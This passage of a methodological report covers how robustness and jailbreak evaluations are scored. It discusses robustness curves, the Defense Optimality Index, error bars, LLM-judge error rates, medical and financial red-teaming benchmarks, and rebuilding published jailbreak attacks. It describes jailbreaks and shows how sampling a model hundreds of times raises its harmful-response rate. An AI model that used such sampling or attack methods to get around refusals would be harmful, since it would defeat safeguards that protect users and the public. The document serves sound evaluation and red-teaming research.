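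Zhang and colleagues warn that RED can overstate an attack's effect when the original error is very low, and they also plot absolute errors. But a high RED sometimes does reflect a large absolute error. Under PGD on the same data, TimesFM had a RED of 30.28, which implies an error of about 0.63, while the errors of the other three models that PGD could attack stayed below 0.08.

For attacks that steer the forecast towards a chosen target, Zhang and colleagues measure the error against that target and reverse the sign, so that a higher score always means a more successful attack. A RED of 0.6 means that such an attack closed 60% of the gap between the forecast and the target, and the score cannot exceed 1. For an untargeted attack, 0.6 means that the error grew by 60%, and the score has no upper limit, so averaging the two kinds of score would be meaningless.

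### Why one budget is not enough

Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed plotting robustness against the size of the allowed change instead of measuring it at a single size. If d_i is the smallest change that makes the model wrong on input i, or 0 if it is already wrong, the robustness curve is

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[d_i > \varepsilon]$$

The curve starts at the clean accuracy and falls as the budget ε grows. If two models' curves cross, the more robust one depends on the budget. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found such crossings among small CIFAR-10 networks trained in different ways. Converted from error rates to robust accuracy, their results for two methods were:

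| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training with a robust loss (KW) | 57% | 43% | 27% |

Adversarial training was the best of four defences at a perturbation budget of 1/255 and the worst at 8/255. Researchers normally use budgets in this range for these images, so they could make adversarial training look like the best or the worst defence by choosing the budget. Risse and colleagues checked 22 papers from three leading conferences and found that 12 reported results at only one budget.

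The area under the curve (the average smallest successful change), which AttackBench uses to score attacks, can also score models. Suppose an attacker needs to change three bases to fool model C on each of five DNA sequences. Model D fails after one change on two of the sequences but withstands five changes on the other three:

| Bases the attacker may change | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
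| Model C | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.0 |
| Model D | 100% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0% | 4.0 |

D has the larger area, but C is the better choice if a real attacker can change at most two bases. The area gives every budget the same weight, including budgets that no real attacker has and budgets so large that the correct label may change.

In July 2026 Scionis and colleagues showed how much rankings depend on the budget. They used AutoAttack to rank 20 CIFAR-10 defences at ten ℓ2 budgets, and 17 of the defences moved by at least five places. On ImageNet, all ten defences moved by at least two places under ℓ∞ budgets. Some of this movement is less alarming than it sounds, because the ranking mostly reflects clean accuracy at very small budgets, and at very large ones most models are so close to zero that a few images can shift a model by several places. Under ℓ∞, Scionis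 and colleagues found only one pair of defences that kept the same order up to the standard budget and then swapped.

### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues propose a ranking that doesn't depend on choosing a budget. They first build a defence frontier, an imaginary model that is as robust on each image as the most robust real model in the pool. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is a model's area divided by the frontier's:

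$$\text{DOI}(f) = \frac{\text{area under the curve of } f}{\text{area under the defence frontier}}$$

In the DNA example, the frontier is the larger of the two distances for each sequence. These values are 3, 3, 6, 6 and 6, and their average is 4.8. C scores 3/4.8, or 63%, and D scores 4/4.8, or 83%.

If we add a model E that withstands nine changes on the first sequence but fails after one on the rest, the frontier rises to 6.2. The scores of C and D fall to 48% and 65%, although neither model has changed. Their order stays the same because every model's area is divided by the same number. For a given type of budget, the DOI therefore ranks models in the same order as the plain area. Scores from different pools aren't comparable, however, because the frontier depends on the pool. Scionis and colleagues have released a fixed pool for this reason.

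The attacks matter more, because they can change the order as well as the scores. If E's distance of 10 came from an attack that failed to find a smaller change, that failure would lower the scores of C and D too. Scionis and colleagues' tests with ℓ0 budgets, which limit how many pixels may change, showed a similar effect. When the query budget rose from 4,000 to 12,000, one model's DOI rose from 60.8% to 64.6%. More queries can only lower a model's own curve, so its score rose because the frontier fell further than its curve did.

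The index also depends on a choice of budgets that isn't visible in the score. At the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, one CIFAR-10 defence had a robust accuracy of 70.3% and another 58.9%. But the second scored slightly higher on the DOI, 60.4% against 59.5%, because it held up better at larger budgets. The area extends to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero, so its endpoint depends on the test image that is hardest to attack. Someone who trusts the labels only up to 0.5 should prefer the first defence. An evaluator could keep the advantages of an area by stopping it at the largest budget where the labels are still reliable.

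A model also needs a separate DOI for each type of budget. The defence that ranked first under ℓ∞ ranked 16th of 20 under ℓ2.

### Combining attacks and tasks

As DEEPSEC's averages showed, the way an evaluator combines several attacks can decide which model wins. Suppose models X and Y each classify 100 inputs correctly before three attacks. The table shows how many stay correct:

| | Model X | Model Y | Better model |
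|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 80 | 50 | X |
| Attack 2 | 80 | 50 | X |
| Attack 3 | 20 | 50 | Y |
| Mean over attacks | 60 | 50 | X |
| Mean rank (1 is best) | 1.33 | 1.67 | X |
| Worst single attack | 20 | 50 | Y |
| Correct under all three attacks | 20 | 10 | X |

On model X, attack 3 breaks everything that the other two break. On Y, the attacks mostly succeed on different inputs, so an attacker who can try all three leaves only 10 correct answers. The worst single attack misses this because it assumes that the attacker must use the same method on every input. Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the worst case for each input, as AutoAttack does:

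$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{a} s_{i,a} \;\le\; \min_{a}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_{i,a}$$

Here s is 1 if the model is still right on input i under attack a, and 0 otherwise. The left side is the robust accuracy. Calculating it requires results for every input, so readers usually can't work it out from a published table of averages.

Mean ranks allow comparison across tasks with different score scales, but they ignore the size of each gap and depend on which other models are in the table. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, give an example with 20 datasets. Algorithm A scores 50 on the first ten and 80 on the rest, and B does the reverse, so they are equally good overall. Adding three more algorithms makes the mean ranks of A and B differ by 1.5 places, which is significant under the usual test. Benavoli and colleagues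 point out that researchers could produce this effect by including several weaker versions of their own algorithm. They recommend tests that use only the two algorithms being compared. Average scores and average ranks can also disagree in practice. In GenoArmory, the model with the lowest average ASR does not have the best average rank.

Because the attacker chooses the attack, the evaluator should score each task by the model's worst result across attacks. The evaluator should publish these scores separately because users choose their tasks, and a hospital that only needs to outline tumours has little use for a score averaged with image captioning. An average over tasks can also serve as a rough summary.

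### How much of a gap is chance

A test set is a sample of the inputs a model could receive, and another sample would give a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics for language models, and the same formulas apply to robust accuracy. For a share p of n independent inputs, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 40% on 1,000 inputs has a standard error of about 1.55 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 37% to 43%. For two models with scores near 40%, each tested on a separate sample of 1,000 inputs, the standard error of the gap is √(1.55² + 1.55²), or about 2.2 points. A three-point gap is therefore weak evidence that one model is more robust.

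If both models face the same inputs, the evaluator can compare them input by input. Many inputs are easy or hard for both models, and these no longer add noise to the comparison. The standard error becomes

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,\mathrm{Corr}(s_A, s_B)}$$

where the last term is the correlation between the two models' results. For right-or-wrong scores, only the inputs on which the models disagree matter. Take two models that score 41.5% and 38.5% on the same 1,000 inputs:

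| Only the first model is right | Only the second model is right | Gap | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 255 | 225 | 3.0 points | 2.2 points | −1.3 to 7.3 |
| 65 | 35 | 3.0 points | 1.0 point | 1.0 to 5.0 |

The accuracies are the same in both rows, but only the second row is good evidence of a difference. Readers can't tell which row applies unless the evaluator publishes the results for each input or the interval for the gap. Pairing also reduces the number of inputs needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point gap, an evaluator needs about 4,200 inputs per model with separate samples, but only about 860 shared inputs if the models disagree on a tenth of them. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can calculate these sample sizes.

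These formulas assume independent inputs, which specialised datasets often lack. A medical dataset may contain several scans of the same patient, and a DNA dataset may contain near-copies of the same gene. If 1,000 sequences come from 100 families of ten, and a model is always right or always wrong on a whole family, the test is only as informative as one with 100 unrelated sequences, and the standard error is 4.9 points rather than 1.5. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test, where many questions concerned the same passage. The usual remedy is to resample whole groups when estimating the error. Underestimates of this kind seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical language-model evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

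Comparing every pair of models on a large leaderboard can also produce many false alarms. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so even if all were equally robust, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would find nine or ten "significant" gaps on average. One solution is Holm's procedure, which *evalci* can apply to every pair. The procedure sorts the pairs by p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if the models were equally robust. The smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/190, the next below 0.05/189, and so on until one fails. An evaluator can also begin by testing whether the models differ at all. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes such a test, which reduces to the ordinary paired test when there are only two models.

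Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, show what careful reporting looks like. They altered the labelled rows that three models read as context, using 24 datasets and five random seeds, and gave a confidence interval for every drop in accuracy. One alteration replaces each value with its rank in its column:

| Model | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
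|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | −8.0 points | −15.1 to −2.4 |
| TabICLv2 | −10.1 points | −18.7 to −3.4 |
| Mitra | −0.4 points | −1.0 to +0.1 |

TabPFNv2 ranks ahead of TabICLv2 on point estimates, but their intervals overlap so much that this order could easily be chance. A paired comparison would be needed to settle it. Mitra is clearly different, which Biloš and colleagues explain by the fact that it first converts its inputs to quantiles, which depend on rank. They also trained simpler models on the same altered rows to see how much of each drop any model would suffer.

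### What repeated runs cover

Many researchers repeat an experiment with several random seeds and report the spread. Luo and colleagues used three seeds and left the variation out of their tables because it never exceeded 2%. But repeated runs on the same test set measure only the randomness that the seeds control, such as an attack's starting point or the order of the training data. Three runs might score 40.1%, 40.2% and 40.3% even when the sampling error from the finite test set is 1.5 points.

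Miller separates the two sources of error. If each input is tested K times, the variance of the average score is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right)$$

Here x is the model's expected score on an input, and σ_i² is the variance between repeated runs on input i. More runs per input shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across inputs. With 1,000 inputs, the standard error is 1.6 points with one run per input and 1.1 with four, and no number of runs can bring it below 0.9.

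How to combine runs also depends on what the seed changes. If it changes how the model was fine-tuned, averaging makes sense, because a user will get one such model and wants to know what to expect. Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread, however, so the 95% interval for their average extends about 2.5 standard deviations either way. If the seed changes only the attack's starting point, the runs are random restarts, and the evaluator should count an input as broken if any of them succeeded.

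### A small fixed set of scores

A benchmark for models with checkable answers needs only a few scores, which the evaluator should choose before running any attacks:

- Clean accuracy, so that readers can see what a defence costs and convert between the other scores.
- Robust accuracy under all attacks combined, at the largest budget where experts still trust the labels.
- Robust accuracy at two or three smaller budgets, to show whether the curves cross.
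- The paired gap between each model and a common reference model, with a 95% interval that accounts for related inputs.

For forecasting, the equivalent is the model's error before and during the attack, in the same units, next to the error of a simple method such as repeating last week's values. If the attacked model does worse than the simple method, its users would be better off with the simple method. Attack success rate belongs in a separate table that compares attacks on the same model and lists the number of successes and attempts.

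For a single ranking, robust accuracy at the largest trusted budget is the best column to sort by, because it describes a specific attacker and doesn't change when someone adds another model. Models that the paired test can't separate should share a rank. In the tests by Scionis and colleagues, two of the leading CIFAR-10 defences scored 67.9% and 67.8% at the standard ℓ∞ budget, a difference of one image in 1,000.

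## Judging attacks on models that generate text

A DNA classifier is wrong when its answer differs from the stored label. But many medical, legal, financial and scientific models write free text, and an attacker usually wants them to give help they should refuse, such as advice on hiding income from the tax authorities. There is no label to compare their replies with, so a judge has to read each one and decide whether the attack succeeded. The judge may be a person, a rule that searches for phrases such as "I cannot help", or another language model. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same request may get a refusal on one run and full instructions on the next.

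Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates (ASRs) are meaningless. They treat an ASR as an estimate, like a survival rate in a drug trial. If more patients survive two years on a new drug than survive three years on the old one, that doesn't show the new drug is better. A fair comparison requires that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and that they estimate them accurately (measurement validity). An evaluator therefore has to specify what counts as success, which harmful requests the test represents, and the conditions under which the attacker works, including the number of tries.

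### One try or many

One published comparison gave a new attack a success rate of 0.89 and an older one 0.31 on the same model. For the new attack, the evaluators drew 392 responses to each request, picked the one that a scoring model rated highest, and counted a success if the judge called it harmful. For the older attack, they drew one response. If each response has a probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in K tries is

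$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each independent try succeeds with probability p = 1%, the chance of at least one success in K = 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The same attack therefore scores 1% when success is measured per try and 98% when it is measured over all 392 tries, so two published rates that use these different methods don't show which attack is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues then measured what resampling achieves without an attack. They sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its replies highly random. For 83% of the requests, the judge rated at least one response harmful. An earlier evaluation had reported 31% for the same requests with one response each, and 88% for the best of 17 attacks with about 50 tries. The judges in the two evaluations were not identical, so the gap between 83% and 88% is approximate. Many of the other attacks scored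 far lower on this model, most of them below 60%. An attack that reports its best result from K tries should therefore have to beat the best of K tries without the attack.

A single-try rate can't be converted into a best-of-K rate. Suppose model A always answers 20 of 100 harmful requests and always refuses the rest, while model B has a 20% chance of answering each one. Both have a single-try rate of 20%. After 50 tries per request, A's rate is still 20%, but B's is almost 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect in Llama 2. As they made its replies more random, the single-try rate stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings, while the best-of-49 rate climbed.

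Evaluators can legitimately report either the single-try rate, which is how often an attack succeeds on one attempt, or the best-of-K rate, which is how often it succeeds at least once in K attempts. An evaluator who saves every response can report both, using the same K for every model and attack.

### How judge errors change the score

Let α be the true share of responses that are harmful. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. Among n responses, αn are harmful, and the judge flags TPR × αn of them on average. It also flags FPR × (1 − α)n of the harmless ones. Adding the two and dividing by n gives the expected score:

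$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally vulnerable systems, both with α = 0.5, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The expected ASR is 0.46 for one and 0.60 for the other. For 100 responses from each system, those figures imply the following counts:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses flagged, out of 50 | 38 | 45 |
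| Harmless responses flagged, out of 50 | 8 | 15 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 80 | 80 |
| ASR | 46% | 60% |

The judge misses more harmful responses from A and raises more false alarms on B. Its overall accuracy hides the difference. An evaluator who knows both error rates for each system can solve the formula for α:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

This gives (0.46 − 0.16)/(0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5 for A and (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5 for B. The correction becomes unstable when a judge is barely better than guessing, because the denominator is then close to zero.

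The choice of judge can change which model appears more vulnerable to an attack. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge built on ChatGPT put it at 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

False alarms inflate the measured ASR far more when an attack gets repeated tries. Suppose a model never gives a harmful response, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses at random. If the evaluator counts a success whenever the judge flags any of 392 responses, the measured ASR is about 98% (1 − 0.99^392).

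The requests in a test can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten "political activities" requests in a published test, which were supposed to violate OpenAI's policy. They found that answering one would clearly violate the policy, answering seven would be borderline and answering two would be acceptable. When a request is acceptable, a judge can correctly record that the model helped even though the model did nothing wrong.

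### An audit with 6,642 human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four widely used judge models on responses from models under attack. The responses came from running five attacks on four open models, using 100 harmful requests from a standard collection. People rated 6,642 of the responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.

The judges did little better than chance on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would score 50%. On requests with no attack, one judge was right 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and 58% on Gemma-27-B. Changing the threshold for calling a response harmful did not help. Another judge's AUC on Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across attacks, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Combining judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all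 of them gave the same wrong verdict.

These results seem to contradict the agreement of over 90% that many benchmarks report for their judges. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of responses. The audit's labellers saw only responses that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, and they rated 5,205 of them harmless and 1,437 harmful. This selection left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge.

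A judge can agree with people on almost all responses and still more than double the ASR. Suppose a test produces 1,000 responses, of which 900 are obvious refusals that the judge always gets right. Of the other 100, 22 are harmful, and the judge guesses on all 100, flagging 11 harmful responses and 39 harmless ones. Its accuracy over the whole test is 95%, but the measured ASR is 5.0% when the true figure is 2.2%.

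Some of the disagreement may also come from different definitions of "harmful". The labellers rated whether a model attempted to comply, even if its instructions would not work, and they counted partial help with heavy caveats as harmful. A judge with a stricter definition would be less accurate against these labels even if it applied its own definition correctly.

One of several remedies the audit proposes is to multiply the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful. On one model, an attack that relies on heavy sampling had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it. But the product equals TPR × α, so it removes false alarms without restoring the harmful responses that the judge missed. In the example above, precision is 11 out of 50, or 22%, and the corrected ASR is 1.1%, half the true figure. The formula with both error rates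 gives the right answer, but it also requires labels for responses that the judge did not flag.

Another remedy is to collect several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flags are correct and the errors are independent, ten flags give a 92% chance that at least one response is harmful. But if the judge applies the wrong criterion for harm to that request, all ten flags may be wrong for the same reason.

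The audit also provides two datasets. ReliableBench keeps the 41 requests that judges handle best, which raises their average accuracy, but only to 70%. A model's score on requests that are easy to judge also may not carry over to subtler ones. JudgeStressTest contains 971 responses that at most one of the judges judged correctly, so developers can use it to test new judges on difficult cases.

### Who writes and judges the specialised tests

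Chaturvedi, Bergerson and Mallick (2026) argue in *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* that general safety tests miss dangers in specialised fields, such as an unsafe laboratory procedure, because they check everyday facts and generic attacks. Researchers in medicine and finance have begun to build their own tests, often using language models to do much of the writing.

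*CARES* (Jiang, 2025) contains more than 18,000 synthetically generated medical prompts at four levels of harm. Some are harmless, which matters because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero. Many of the models tested also refused safe requests with unusual wording. Three tests from 2026 divide the work between experts and language models. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) tests whether medical advice stays safe when a seriously ill user plans to treat themselves and keeps asking for help. *FinSafetyBench* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) and *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) test how models respond to requests for help with financial misconduct.

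| Test | Items | Who wrote them | Who judged the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamil and Schmitt | 500 three-turn conversations | A language model; two physicians reviewed them all | GPT-4o |
| Hou and colleagues | 1,881 requests | Language models, mostly from court cases and exam questions; three finance students checked them | Qwen3-32B |
| Dimino and colleagues | 989 requests | Financial experts wrote the first ones; language models expanded them | Three language models, by majority vote |

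These tests define success differently. A model might, for example, explain how to commit an offence but warn that it is illegal. Jamil and Schmitt give no credit for warnings, so they rate unsafe medical guidance as unsafe whatever surrounds it. Dimino and colleagues count such an answer in their ASR but penalise it less in their severity score. Hou and colleagues rate answers from 1 to 10 and count only a 10 as a success. Answers rated 8 or 9 include illegal steps alongside warnings or lawful advice, so a warning can turn a successful attack into a failed one. Hou and colleagues' ASRs therefore can't be compared with the others, even for the same model.

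Dimino and colleagues also include agreement between the judges in their severity score, so an answer that all three label harmful counts for more than one they disagree on. But the judges in the audit were often wrong about the same answers, so such agreement is weak evidence that a label is correct.

### What high agreement can hide

Hou and colleagues report that their judge agreed with the majority vote of three finance-trained annotators 93.6% of the time, with a true positive rate of 91.5% and a false positive rate of 4.2%. For each of three attacks, the annotators labelled about 50 responses that the judge had classified as successes and 50 that it had classified as failures. The reported rates imply that about 6 of the 150 judged successes were really failures, and about 13 of the 150 judged failures (9%) were really successes.

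That 9% matters most when the judge reports few successes. Under one attack, the finance model XuanYuan had an ASR of 6.5% on English requests about financial crime. If 9% of the responses the judge marked as failures were actually successes, the true rate would be about 15%, and the judge would have caught fewer than half of the harmful answers. The TPR of 91.5% applies to a sample in which half the responses were successes by design.

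XuanYuan gave harmful answers to 34.8% of the same kind of request with no attack, so its low score here means that this attack made harmful answers less likely. Because an attacker can always send the plain request, a best-attack score should include it.

Judges can also give similar ASRs while disagreeing about individual answers. Hou and colleagues rescored one attack on Qwen2.5 with four judges and concluded that the model's vulnerability does not depend on the judge. On English financial crimes, their main judge gave an ASR of 93.1% and a keyword rule gave 80.4%. But the correlation between those two judges' decisions on English responses was −0.07, so they did not tend to flag the same answers.

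In a fuller check by Jamil and Schmitt, two physicians independently labelled 1,200 responses as safe, leaky (partial disclosure) or unsafe, without knowing which model had written each response or what the judge had decided. They agreed on 92.2%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.858. After the physicians settled their differences, the judge matched the final labels 94.3% of the time.

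The judge flagged 531 of the 582 unsafe responses and 10 of the other 618, a true positive rate of 91.2% and a false positive rate of 1.6%. It therefore reported 45.1% of the sample as unsafe, while the physicians found 48.5%. Across all 12,000 responses in the study, the judge labeled 47.5% unsafe. If its error rates were the same there, the true figure was about 51%. The judge was much less accurate on the middle category. Of the 72 responses it labeled leaky, the physicians considered 34 unsafe.

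### Why the labels need domain experts

Lay readers and automated judges can usually recognise a refusal, but may not notice that a fluent medical answer leaves out an urgent step. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026), clinicians reviewed 760 responses from medical models, a tenth of the total. The automated judge had tended to give too much credit to answers whose sympathetic wording hid missing safety actions. Most of the clinicians' corrections concerned critical topics such as chest pain, suicidal thoughts and drug interactions.

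Experts also disagree, sometimes more than the figures from Jamil and Schmitt suggest. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), two radiology readers labelled the answer options in a set of test questions. They agreed on whether an option was unsafe for 79.4% of the options, but on whether it was high-risk for only 59.8%. The differences were systematic, because the reader without board certification called more options risky. Adding more readers like either of them would not remove this difference, so the evaluator has to decide where the threshold lies and write it down.

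Agreement between physicians can even depend on which model wrote the answer. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared two groups of physicians who checked the same answers from 11 models against detailed lists of criteria. Their agreement ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 across models, on a scale where 1 is perfect. If physicians find one model's answers harder to assess, an automated judge may too, and its errors will then differ between models, as they do for systems A and B.

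No current judge model seems reliable across a whole field. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared several with physicians on five clinical tasks, and none matched the level of agreement among physicians on every task. The three proprietary judges also disagreed about the same responses. The study found no systematic tendency for judges to favour answers from their own model, a bias that Chouldechova and colleagues list as a risk.

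### What a validation report should contain

A good report lets readers recalculate the ASR with the judge's errors removed. It should include:

- The written definition of success, with examples of borderline answers. It should cover answers with warnings, partial answers, and instructions that would not work.
- The experts' qualifications, what information was hidden from them, and how often they agreed before discussing their labels.
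- The way the evaluator chose responses for checking. The sample needs some that the judge passed as well as some that it flagged, and the report should give the share of each in the full test.
- Counts of correct and incorrect decisions for each model and each attack, because one overall accuracy figure can hide the differences that distort a ranking.
- The number of tries per request, and whether the judge, or a similar model, helped to choose the response that it then scored.
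- The judge's exact version and instructions, since a hosted model can change.

A judge's errors need to be counted separately for each set of answers because its error rate may differ between them. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) reports 95.37% agreement between its judge and trained annotators over 3,864 decisions, all on answers from one model, and warns against assuming that the judge is equally reliable on other models' answers.

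Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, shows how much measured rates can depend on the judge. The study tests whether a cautious prompt makes clinical models less likely to give confident answers on too little evidence, and involves no attacker. According to one judge, such answers fell from 49.3% to 24.7%, a drop of 24.7 points before rounding. According to another, the drop in the same answers was only 13.1 points. When clinicians checked the first judge, they found it had flagged every unsafe answer but also 45% of the safe ones. A judge with those error rates would be expected to flag at least 45% of any set of answers, so the rates cannot apply to the set where it flagged 24.7%. The mismatch may arise because some of the clinicians' samples deliberately included extra cases on which the two judges disagreed.

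Checking each model separately takes many labels. Jamil and Schmitt's physicians labelled 150 responses per model, of which about 73 were unsafe on average. With 73 unsafe responses, a TPR of 91% has a 95% margin of error of about seven points. Grok 4.3 gave unsafe guidance in 35.6% of conversations and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97.2%, a gap too large for errors of that size to explain, though they could easily explain the gap between DeepSeek v4 Pro (86.6%) and Llama 4 Maverick (90.6%).

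## Code, stored examples and repeated runs

Researchers can check a robustness score by rerunning the original code to see whether they get the same number, or by writing new code from the published description to see whether they reach the same finding, such as that one model is more robust than another. A benchmark's maintainers also aim to keep its scores informative as attacks improve, which means some scores have to fall.

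Repeatable results can still be wrong or out of date. The attack on self-ensembles that exceeded its own budget gives the same wrong result on every run. New code written to the stated budget would probably have exposed the error. A benchmark that reruns perfectly can also be out of date because its attacks are outdated.

### What to keep and why

| What to keep | Why others need it |
|---|---|
| Exact weights, including every fine-tuned checkpoint | Two fine-tuned copies of one backbone can differ in robustness |
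| Tokeniser and preprocessing versions | Another version may turn the same file into a different input |
| Attack code, settings and stopping rule | Defaults such as the number of restarts change an attack's strength |
| Random seeds | They fix starting points and sampling, as far as the hardware allows |
| The result for every input | Others can recompute scores, error bars and worst cases |
| Judge version, prompt and scoring formula | A different judge can reverse a ranking |
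| Queries, hardware and running time | A weak result may only reflect a short search |

An exact rerun requires nearly everything in the table. Someone writing new code relies more on the description, but can use the original per-input results to find where the two versions disagree. Maintainers need the weights most, because they can't test new attacks on a model that is no longer available.

Small omissions can change a result completely. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, used a judge that rates how specific and how convincing an answer is, each from 1 to 5. The published scoring method rescales the ratings before averaging them:

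$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

Here s and c are the two ratings, and r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A score above 0.5 counts as a successful attack, so ratings of 2 and 3 give 0.375, a failure. An earlier thesis on the same experiments printed the equation without the rescaling. Averaging the raw ratings would give every answer that wasn't a refusal a score of at least 1, so all of them would count as successes.

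Attack settings can change which attack appears stronger. On one model, Nguyen and colleagues found that an attack that rewrites requests succeeded 64% of the time, while another succeeded 32% of the time. After they changed how many attempts and separate searches the attacks could make, the first attack's success rate fell to 16% and the second's rose to 66%.

Stopping rules also limit what others can check later. Many attacks stop as soon as a judge accepts a response. If a stricter judge then rejects that response, nobody can tell whether another attempt would have succeeded.

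### Rebuilding published attacks

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested on a large scale whether published findings on jailbreaks can be reproduced with new code. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to make a language model answer requests it should refuse. The team's system of AI agents reads a paper about a jailbreak and writes working code for the attack. They used it to rebuild 30 attacks and ran each under settings matched to the original paper.

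On average, the rebuilt attacks succeeded 0.26 percentage points more often than the published ones, but individual gaps ranged from −16 to +20 points and largely cancelled out. The mean absolute gap, calculated from the printed success rates, was 5.9 points. Fang and colleagues report 5.7, apparently because three entries in their column of differences don't match the rates beside them. With gaps of this size, a rebuilt attack can confirm that the original works, but not that it beats another attack by three points.

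When a rebuilt attack fell more than 10 points short of its published rate, the system's agents looked for the cause and tried again. They did not do this for an attack that came out 20 points too high, so the average gap is probably higher than it would be if they had treated both cases the same way.

Access to the original code made a large difference on five of the attacks, which the team chose partly because their rebuilt versions had done unusually well. The versions that the system built from the papers alone succeeded 66.5% of the time on average, and those it built with the code succeeded 86.3% of the time. The papers had reported 77.0%, so the average went from 10.5 points below the published figure to 9.3 points above it. The code made the attacks stronger mainly by supplying details that the papers left out.

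### Why a table of averages is not enough

Suppose a benchmark tests two DNA models on 100 altered sequences. Model A gets 60 right and model B gets 56. Biologists later find that 10 of the alterations changed the sequence's true function, so those items should not count. Given only the averages, A's corrected score could be anywhere from 50/90 to 60/90 (56% to 67%) and B's from 46/90 to 56/90 (51% to 62%), so nobody can tell which model is ahead.

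With per-input logs, anyone can remove the ten items and recount. If A was marked correct on nine of them and B on two, the corrected scores are 51/90 for A and 54/90 for B, which reverses the ranking.

Researchers can also use logs to score the same attacks again with a different judge. Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *COPEX*, tested nine language models that use external tools, and saved a trace of what each model read, wrote and did. One language model judged the attacks whose success depended on interpretation, and a second later judged the same traces. The two agreed on 84.2% of 1,892 trials. Under the first judge, attacks succeeded on GPT-4.1 76.5% of the time and on the small open model Llama-3.2 74.1% of the time. Under the second, the rates were 73.2% and 50.5%, which widened the gap between the two models from about two points to almost 23. The research team has released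 its code and scenarios and has promised to add the traces, but until it does, only the team can repeat this check.

Item-level records can show that a test measures the wrong thing. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) examines 1,000 questions meant to test simple deduction, such as working out which animal Emily the wolf is afraid of. It groups the questions by which models got them right, and the groups largely match the correct answers, with "sheep" in one, "wolf" in another, and "mouse" and "cat" in a third. The scores therefore depended partly on which animals a model tended to name.

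Publishing such records takes some work but no new model runs, because every evaluation already produces them. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) defines a shared format that links each per-input record to the score it contributed to, and provides software that converts the logs of three common evaluation tools.

### Stored adversarial examples

The altered inputs are also worth keeping. Running a model on 1,000 stored examples takes 1,000 forward passes, while a new attack on the same number of inputs, with 2,000 queries each, takes two million. Developers can run the stored set after every update as a regression test, which checks whether an old weakness has returned. Researchers can also use it for transfer studies, which measure how often examples made for one model fool another.

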